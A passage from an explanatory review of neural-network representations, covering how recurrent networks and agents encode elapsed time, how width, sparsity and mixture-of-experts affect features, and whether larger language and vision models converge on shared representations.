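| Neuron 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |

Going from circle to square adds (2, 2) for both colours, so α is 1. The common function ReLU replaces the two negative numbers with zero, so the change becomes (2, 1) for red and (1, 2) for blue, and α falls to 0.8. Yang, Saxe and Latham prove that ReLU and a smoother function, erf, both have this effect in infinitely wide networks, and they find evidence of it in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. Training with erf otherwise follows the linear theory closely, but with ReLU, alignment depends more on the inputs and less on the targets.

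The theory also relates α to how well a probe transfers. If a probe learns to recognize squares from red examples alone, its error rate on blue ones is approximately

Φ(−αd)

where Φ is the normal distribution function and d measures how well separated blue squares and circles are. With d = 3, raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the error from 27% to 7% to 1%. Someone who called a code general once a probe transferred with 90% accuracy would report a switch somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, although α had risen steadily.

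The formula for the final score doesn't include the number of neurons, so the theory gives no reason to expect a threshold at any particular width. It does predict that deeper networks align their concepts better, and larger language models usually have more layers, so alignment could plausibly improve somewhat with size. But the theory covers only two concepts, in networks that learn by minimizing squared error. A narrow language model has to represent a huge number of concepts in a limited number of dimensions, and the theory doesn't address whether this could produce a threshold.

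## Does it matter how a network is connected, apart from its size?

Whether densely connected networks form richer representations, as many people expect, depends on what "densely connected" means. It can mean that a network has loops, that few of its weights are zero, that its layers are wide, or that most of it is active on every input. Loops help a network keep track of time, and width gives it room for more features. But there is evidence that having more zero weights can also help. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) spread a fixed number of nonzero weights over wider networks, and these sparser networks made better predictions.

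### How a loop keeps time

A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself. At step t it computes

h(t) = σ(Wh(t−1) + Ux(t) + b)

where x(t) is the current input, h(t−1) is the activation from the previous step, and W and U are tables of weights. Since h(t−1) depended on h(t−2), and so on, the activation can carry traces of everything the network has received. A transformer has no such loop and relies on attention to look back.

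Even a tiny loop can measure the time since an event. The table shows three ways to do it.

| Steps since the event | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter (add 1 each step) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fading trace (halve each step) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Rotating pair (quarter turn each step) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

A linear probe could read elapsed time directly from the counter. The rotating pair returns to its starting point after four steps, so it can't distinguish step 4 from step 0, but it is well suited to marking every fourth step.

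Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, found something like the counter. They trained agents, networks that choose actions to earn rewards, to reproduce the interval between two flashes on a screen. The flashes came 10 to 100 video frames apart, and the agent then had to wait equally long before looking at a target. One agent had an LSTM, a type of recurrent layer that learns what to keep and what to discard. It did the task almost perfectly, even on intervals not in its training. The main component of its activations rose between the flashes, then fell back to its starting level over the same amount of time.

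A second agent had no recurrent layer, but it still learned the task, more slowly and less accurately. After the first flash, its gaze moved along a fixed path. At the second flash, it turned onto another path that led to the target. Where the agent looked determined what it saw, which created a feedback loop through the environment and meant that its position on the path could serve as a clock.

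That strategy doesn't work if the agent can't affect what it sees. Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, trained an agent with an LSTM to mark every fourth frame of a video. It kept doing this when the video was blank. A network without recurrent connections would give the same output for every blank frame, so the timing must have come from the recurrence.

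The LSTM's activations oscillated with a period of four frames, like the rotating pair. A simple linear layer chose the actions from these activations, so it could only pick out every fourth frame if the activations contained a pattern with that period. In Deverett and colleagues' task, the interval changed from trial to trial, so one fixed rhythm would not have been enough. But the task doesn't fully determine how a network represents time. *Task-Parametrized Dynamics* reports that recurrent networks trained on the same task can do this by oscillating or by gradually accumulating a signal.

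### One path at different speeds

In *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, Bi and Zhou (2020) studied recurrent networks of 256 units in which every unit connects to every other. A network received two pulses 600 to 1,200 milliseconds apart. After a delay, it received a "go" signal and had to wait as long as the interval between the pulses before responding.

After the first pulse, the activations followed almost the same path whatever the interval, so the point they had reached by the second pulse encoded the interval's length. By the end of the wait before production, the network stored the interval as a position along a nearly straight line. It then produced the interval by running through a sequence of activations at a speed inversely proportional to its length, so it ran half as fast for 1,200 milliseconds as for 600. This scaling was nearly perfect in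 a part of the activations that contained about 40% of their variance.

In another task, the network also had to respond at the location of the first pulse. Its activity varied with time and location along nearly perpendicular directions. A decoder trained to read elapsed time at one location did better than chance at others, so the code for time was partly abstract across locations.

All of these networks had every possible connection, so they can't show whether density helps. Training made connections from units that peaked early to units that peaked later stronger, on average, than connections in the opposite direction, which helps activity pass along a chain.

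Zhou, Masmanidis and Buonomano (2022), in *Encoding time in neural dynamic regimes with distinct computational tradeoffs*, also found a link between a network's connections and how it encodes time. They trained networks of 200 units on two tasks that required identical timed outputs. In one task, the level of a continuous input indicated whether to respond early or late, and in the other, one of two brief cues did. The networks encoded time differently in the two tasks, and this was associated with differences in their connections. Neither the number of units nor the required output can explain these differences.

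### Units that fire at set delays

In the hippocampus and other parts of the brain, "time cells" fire one after another following an event, sometimes over several minutes (*Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, 2026). In *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) looked for similar units in agents with 128 recurrent units. One task was to judge which of two stimuli lasted longer. The other, which required no timing, was to remember a stimulus during a delay and then choose the alternative.

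Time cells appeared in both tasks, as did "ramping cells", whose activity steadily rises or falls. But almost all units in untrained networks also met the criteria for time cells. A unit qualifies if its average activity varies reliably with elapsed time, and activity in a recurrent network with random weights can easily vary this way.

Random activity of this kind can be enough to keep time. When Deverett and colleagues left an LSTM's weights at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the agent, the agent learned the interval task as well as before. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) examines the related idea that a network's starting configuration leads to time cells. It studies a state-space model, a recurrent design whose state changes by a linear rule. After the model was trained on a duration task, 21.0% of its units were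 time cells and 61.8% were ramping cells.

In Lin and colleagues' agents, ramping cells appeared only with training and seem to come from estimating future rewards. If an agent values a reward 10% less for every step it has to wait, a reward of 1 is worth 0.73 when it is three steps away, then 0.81, 0.9 and 1 as it gets closer. The estimate rises throughout the delay even if the agent has no need to measure time. When Lin and colleagues gave agents separate pathways for estimating rewards and choosing actions, ramping cells were common in the reward pathway and almost absent from the action pathway.

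Bi and Zhou also found signals for elapsed time in tasks that didn't require timing. These signals were stronger when the delay always had the same length, which lets a network anticipate when the delay will end, and when the network had also learned a timing task.

It is less clear that networks use these cells to measure time. Lin and colleagues found that setting time cells to zero hurt the agents' performance no more than setting random units to zero. But if most units are time cells, a random selection will also consist mostly of time cells, so this comparison reveals little. Better evidence is that a linear decoder could read elapsed time just as accurately on trials where the agent misjudged the durations as on trials where it was right, so the errors don't seem to come from an inaccurate representation of elapsed time.

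Whether recurrent units carried information about time also depended on what else was changing during the delay. In a version of the memory task where agents could move around during the delay, the units carried significant information about location but not about time.

### Representing a whole stretch of behaviour

A network that predicts actions may benefit from representing goals that last for many steps. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, use the term temporal abstraction for a representation of behaviour that spans many steps towards a goal. They trained models to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order. A transformer learned from agents in a grid world, and a state-space model learned from a simulated four-legged robot. The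 training data contained the agents' observations and actions, but not their destinations.

A linear probe could read the current subgoal, such as the next coloured location, from the transformer's residual stream. The probe's confidence increased as the agent's moves made the destination clearer, which resembles the belief states that transformers form about hidden processes.

To test whether they could use these codes to control the models, the researchers learned a table U for each subgoal and changed the activation e at each step to

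e_new = e + Ue

Switching the tables on in the right order let both models complete tasks with longer sequences of subgoals than in training, and with subgoals in new orders. This worked best in the middle layers, although the probe could decode the subgoal all the way to the last layer. Modell found a similar gap between where steering worked and where decoding worked when he steered dates in Llama-2-7B.

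The tables might have supplied some of the behaviour, since the researchers trained them with labelled subgoals. In a further experiment, they removed the labels and trained a second network to choose which table to use. This network learned to keep one table for many steps before switching to another, and each table led the model to a meaningful goal. This is stronger evidence that the original models had already organized behaviour into subgoals.

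Such codes can make learning from rewards much easier. A task that takes 20 moves, with four options for each, has about a trillion possible sequences. If the task is instead treated as four subgoals, each chosen from eight, there are only 4,096. Kobayashi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on choices between internal controllers could solve tasks with rare rewards that ordinary fine-tuning failed to solve.

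The transformer's success suggests that a network doesn't need an internal loop to represent subgoals. But Kobayashi and colleagues used the two designs in different environments, so their results don't show which represents subgoals better.

Networks with and without loops can also store content in a similar form. Zhang and McCoy trained three types of recurrent network to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. Their formula, which combines each item with its position, approximated the networks' final activations with an average R² of 0.94. A version that combines words with their grammatical roles reached more than 0.60 for simple sentences in three large language models. The inputs differed, so the loops may not explain the gap between these scores.

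### How width makes room for features

A wider network can store more features in superposition because their directions interfere less. In a space with d dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√d. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, and because the direction is random, each square averages 1/d, so a coordinate is typically about 1/√d in size.

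If k other features are each active with a strength of 1, their overlaps partly cancel, and the typical error in reading a feature is about √(k/d). The table gives this error for 25 active features.

| Width d | Typical overlap | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A network can do better than random directions, but only up to a point. If it has n directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least

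√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

With 50,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair has to overlap by 0.015.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that this interference helps explain why larger language models make better predictions. They trained small networks to compress lists of features and reconstruct them. When a network represented only the most common features, without overlap, its error depended on how often the missing ones occurred. When it represented all the features in superposition, its error was inversely proportional to the network's width across a wide range of feature frequencies.

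They then examined the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families of language models, which ranged from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and used its row in the model's final table of weights as its direction. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width. The part of the prediction loss that depends on model size fell as 1/d^0.91, close to the predicted 1/d, so doubling the width removes about 47% of this part of the loss.

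Random directions would also give a squared overlap of 1/d, so this measurement doesn't show that training arranged the tokens especially well. Larger models in these families also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from depth. They measured overlaps between tokens, not between features for dates or concepts. Still, their account predicts that models improve gradually as they get wider, with no threshold at which features suddenly appear.

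Extra capacity should help only when features compete for it. Changing the number of units had little effect on Deverett and colleagues' agents, probably because representing one interval takes very little capacity.

### Fewer connections that are easier to read

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied density directly by training transformers on Python code and setting all but the largest weights in each table to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activation. In a sparse model, these parts had about one sixteenth as many connections as in a dense model with a similar prediction loss.

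One task is to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The sparse model does this with only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the place where the closing mark belongs.

Another circuit represents how deeply a list is nested inside other lists. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes, so they may represent depth in a similar way.

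Small circuits make a representation easier to read, but not necessarily richer. Making a network sparser by setting more of its weights to zero, while keeping the total number of weights the same, made its predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, which also makes it sparser, improved predictions and made the circuits smaller.

A million nonzero weights fill a table of 1,000 by 1,000, but only 1% of a table of 10,000 by 10,000. The larger table gives training many more ways to place the same number of connections. This counts against the idea that density itself makes representations rich. But sparse models are still inefficient, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability.

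*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that, in weight-sparse transformers, researchers can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time. This wasn't true of dense models, including Pythia-70M.

None of these studies measures how well a network represents time while varying only its density. Density can't strictly be varied alone, because changing it also changes either the number of nonzero weights or the width. Bi and Zhou's network has 256 units, and so 65,536 possible connections. At 10% density, it would have about 6,600 connections, and keeping the original number at that density would require about 810 units. Training both of these sparse networks and decoding elapsed time from each would help separate the effect of density from those of width and the number of weights.

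### Using part of the network at a time

A mixture-of-experts model replaces a feed-forward block with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. If it selects 4 of 64 equally large experts, one sixteenth of the experts' weights are used for that token. Nearly all the weights are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues class these models as dense. They suggest that using different weights for different tokens might help a model keep its computations separate, but they didn't test this.

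Such a model has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the number active on each token. A fair comparison with a dense model would have to match one and report the other. None of these studies makes that comparison, for time or for any other property.

The calculation about width suggests one limit on what experts can add. They all write to the same residual stream, so extra experts give a model more weights for storing facts but no more dimensions for keeping active features apart.

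## Do networks grow more alike inside as they get larger?

If two networks with different designs and starting weights end up with the same internal structure, that structure is unlikely to be an accident of either one. It probably comes from something they have in common, such as their training data or the world the data describes. Convergence is therefore evidence of abstraction, and researchers can look for it without labels. More capable networks seem to be more alike in which inputs they represent as similar. But the match is far from complete, and researchers dispute how much of the increase comes from the way they measure it.

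### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows.

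Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks might become more alike. Fewer representations suit a network that has to do many tasks, so two such networks are more likely to end up with the same one. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to be stronger in larger networks, which would make them less likely to use their extra capacity for complicated solutions that differ from one network to the next.

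They also work out where the convergence would end in a simplified world. They consider contrastive learners, networks that learn to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. The ideal learner gives observations a and b vectors whose product is

f(a)·f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

If two events occur together three times as often as they would by chance, the first term is log 3, or about 1.1. If each event produces exactly one picture and one description, the pictures co-occur exactly as often as the descriptions, so a vision network and a language network would learn the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences lose information, and some ideas, such as a belief in free speech, are hard to show in a picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover such cases.

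### Counting shared neighbours

To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues give one a set of images and the other their captions. For each item, they list the k nearest items in each model and calculate the share that appears on both lists. Suppose two models place five items along a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Wolf | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
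| Language model | 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 11 |

The dog's nearest neighbour is the cat in the vision model and the wolf in the language model. The other four items have the same nearest neighbour in both, so the score with k = 1 is 4/5 = 0.8. For n items, unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 1/4 here. The score doesn't depend on the distances themselves, so moving the car and the bus to 100 and 102 in one model wouldn't change it.

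Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. Those that performed well on a wide range of visual tasks had representations more similar to one another than those that performed poorly. They then compared language models with vision models on captioned images from Wikipedia. The language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of the vision models. But performance can improve because of more parameters, more data or better training, and these comparisons don't isolate the effect of any one of them.

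The highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, meaning they shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten neighbours. With 1,024 items, they would share 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Some of it may come from information the captions omit, since more detailed captions raised the scores.

### Scores that rise without any agreement

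*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even if their activations are unrelated. One such score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures whether two networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. The CKA score expected by chance rises as the activations get wider relative to the number of inputs. Depth also raises chance scores because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 40-layer models have 1,600.

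To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. This gave a threshold τ that shuffled data rarely exceeds. They then rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

Scores below τ count as zero. They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which are several generations old. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' performance ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

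Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 still suggests some trend in CKA, although they say the trend has largely disappeared.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA is higher in layers whose activations vary in many directions, and the layers with the highest chance level tend to determine the threshold, even if the best real match is in another layer. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so calibration has turned an increase into a decrease. In the first LLaMA family, the trend went from 0.68 to −0.85 after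 calibration. When Shi and colleagues used the middle or last layer instead of searching for the best one, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. Whether models converge on the overall pattern of distances is therefore still open.

The neighbour score depends on how many items researchers use. According to Shi and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues found that it collapses on much larger sets of images and captions. Ten neighbours are about the closest 1% of 1,024 items but only the closest 0.001% of a million, so the models must agree on much finer distinctions in the larger set. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of items, the score stayed fairly stable.

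They also offer a reason why models might share neighbours but not distances. In a simplified setting, they prove that two contrastive learners with different training objectives can learn the same order of distances on different scales. Where one learns a squared distance D, the other learns

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a constant called the temperature. If t is 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The closer pair is still closer, so every item keeps its neighbours, but the ratio between the distances has changed. A low CKA score doesn't have to mean that two networks have learned different relationships.

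### The same layout with different neighbours

Language models can also arrange sentences similarly overall but differ much more in how they rank the distances between nearby sentences. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They measured the distance between every pair of sentences in each model, then calculated the rank correlation of these distances between models, which was about 0.53 for sentences from the web.

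They then kept only the pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest neighbours in at least one of the two models. The correlation was about 0.10 when the nearest neighbours were the closest 0.5% of sentences, and 0.31 when they were the closest 20%.

One of their simulations shows how this can happen. They made two representations of 20 points in five groups, keeping the groups in the same positions but shuffling the points within each group. The overall correlation was 0.93, while the correlation among nearest neighbours was −0.16. Two libraries could differ in the same way if they kept law, cooking and travel in the same rooms but arranged the books in each room differently. Models that differed like this would share broad categories but not the finer distinctions within them.

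The fall from 0.53 to 0.10 probably overstates the difference, because choosing pairs that are close in either model lowers the correlation by itself. If two models were unrelated, about half of the chosen pairs would be close in the first model and at a random distance in the second, and the other half would be the reverse. With evenly spread ranks, this gives a correlation of about −0.6, so 0.10 is well above chance. Wu and Khosla also point out that their result doesn't contradict that of Gröger and colleagues, because Wu and Khosla compared near and distant sentences within pairs of models, whereas Gröger and colleagues asked which kind of agreement grows as models improve.

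The shared arrangement reflects more than which words a sentence contains. When Wu and Khosla scrambled the word order for one model, the correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.22, but paraphrasing lowered it only to 0.44. Changes such as replacing "nobody is riding the bicycle" with "a person is riding the bicycle" lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. But the correlation barely changed when one model was given "The president advised the doctor" and the other "The doctor advised the president". Lists of invented words still gave a correlation of 0.31, so some of the agreement must come from properties other than meaning.

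### Neurons that recur

Networks might also share individual neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same inputs in separately trained models. They ran about 10 million tokens through two language models of similar size and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match, so no neuron could belong to more than one pair.

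They compared models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The number of Rosetta neurons followed a power law:

number of Rosetta neurons = c × (total neurons)^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, both for these models and for vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. If α is 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has four times as many Rosetta neurons, but their share of the total is 40% of what it was in the smaller network. Larger networks therefore have more neurons in common, even though a growing majority of their neurons have no match. Untrained networks had very few matches and no consistent trend with size, so having more candidate neurons can't explain the increase.

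Rosetta neurons also became more selective in larger models. In Pythia, their output directions increasingly favoured a small set of tokens, while other neurons' didn't. For the vision model OpenCLIP, another AI model judged whether the images that most activated a neuron had one thing in common. The share that passed rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and fell among the rest.

Dravid and colleagues explain this split as a result of limited capacity. They rank features by how useful they are for prediction, and assume that the usefulness of the feature with rank r is proportional to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. A network can give a feature a neuron of its own or mix it with others, but the total amount of isolation it can provide grows only in proportion to its number of neurons. If sᵣ measures how well the network isolates feature r, the best allocation is

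sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. The cutoff itself grows as the number of neurons to the power 1/β.

With β = 2, for example, moving the cutoff from rank 20 to rank 40 takes about four times as many neurons. The isolation of the feature ranked 10 then rises from 3 to 15, and that of the feature ranked 30 rises from 0 to 0.78. Useful features therefore become cleaner, and more of them become clean enough to match across networks. The larger network also represents many additional features of lower rank. Dravid and colleagues assume that the total number of features grows at least as fast as the number of neurons. Since the number of well-isolated features grows more slowly, the remaining neurons hold mixtures that differ between networks, and on average they become less selective.

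The new shared neurons tend to represent specialized content. In larger Pythia models, Rosetta neurons responded more often to code and mathematics. Additional data can't explain the change, because all the Pythia models trained on the same text. Comparing neurons can miss other shared structure, because two networks could store the same feature along directions that don't line up with single neurons.

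### Models and brains

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains share the representation that networks are converging on, larger language models should also match brain activity better. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* provides some related evidence from Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, each at 19 checkpoints between step 1 and step 143,000. The researchers used linear models to predict brain scans from the networks' activations, after averaging the scans across five people who had read 1,000 sentences.

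As Pythia-1B trained, its activations predicted brain scans better in every language region examined. The best predictions came from a group of middle and upper layers where activations changed relatively smoothly from one token to the next. The researchers measured smoothness by curvature, the average angle by which the path of activations turns between tokens. Checkpoints with lower curvature predicted the scans better, with a median correlation of −0.93 across regions.

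That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, since any two things that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated. After the researchers controlled for training steps and differences between layers, lower curvature went with better predictions in all six comparisons (five regions and their average) at 1 billion parameters, but in only two at 70 million and one at 160 million.

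This comparison of model sizes concerns the link between curvature and brain predictions, so it doesn't show that the larger models predicted the scans better. The study is also correlational, so something else that develops during training might make activations both smoother and more useful for predicting brain activity. The researchers suggest testing whether smoothness itself matters by training models directly to have lower curvature. They also acknowledge that models and brains may both be responding to simple statistical properties of the text.

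### The world or the training data?

Most language models learn from web text, much of which probably overlaps, so they could become more alike by learning the same writing habits, even if none of them gets closer to a model of reality. Word co-occurrence alone can produce shared shapes. For example, static word vectors for years form a curve with kinks at the two world wars. If separate networks share those kinks, they have converged on what people write about rather than on time itself.

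Picozzi (2026) tested the influence of data directly in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*. He trained a transformer and two types of recurrent network on eight pairs of synthetic languages. The languages in each pair had the same token frequencies and were equally unpredictable, but followed different rules for which token comes next. He compared how far apart the networks' predictions were in different contexts. Switching the language reproduced more than 99% of the difference he had built into the pair, while switching the type of network had almost no effect.

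But this measures the networks' outputs, and two networks that accurately predict the same language must have similar outputs, even though their activations can differ. Across ten language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, Picozzi found an average rank agreement of 0.88 for the distances between outputs, but only 0.62 for the distances between activations in the middle layers. Some of the apparent convergence may come from larger models being better at prediction.

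Agreement between language and vision models is better evidence that networks learn something beyond writers' habits. Picozzi compared two language models with a vision model trained without text and found a rank agreement of 0.39. Controlling for how often words occur together in text removed only 16% of this agreement. The control may have missed more complicated patterns in the text. People also choose what to photograph, so images and text could both reflect human interests as well as facts about the world.

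The measured similarity also depends on the choice of test items. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that activations depend on the inputs as well as the model, so the model alone is unlikely to explain why two sets of activations are similar. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the philosophical objection that the similarity might reflect a spurious correlation, and that we need a further criterion to say what the networks represent.

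To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the world and the text independently. They could simulate two towns and write several collections of text about each. Some would describe the same town but mention its streets and buildings at different rates. Others would describe different towns but match in how often each pair of words occurs together, so that they differed only in what their sentences meant. The networks trained on matching word-pair counts should be most alike if networks learn mainly from word associations, while those trained on the same town should be most alike if they learn its layout. Repeating this with larger networks and the same amount of text would show whether adding parameters moves networks from the first pattern towards the second.
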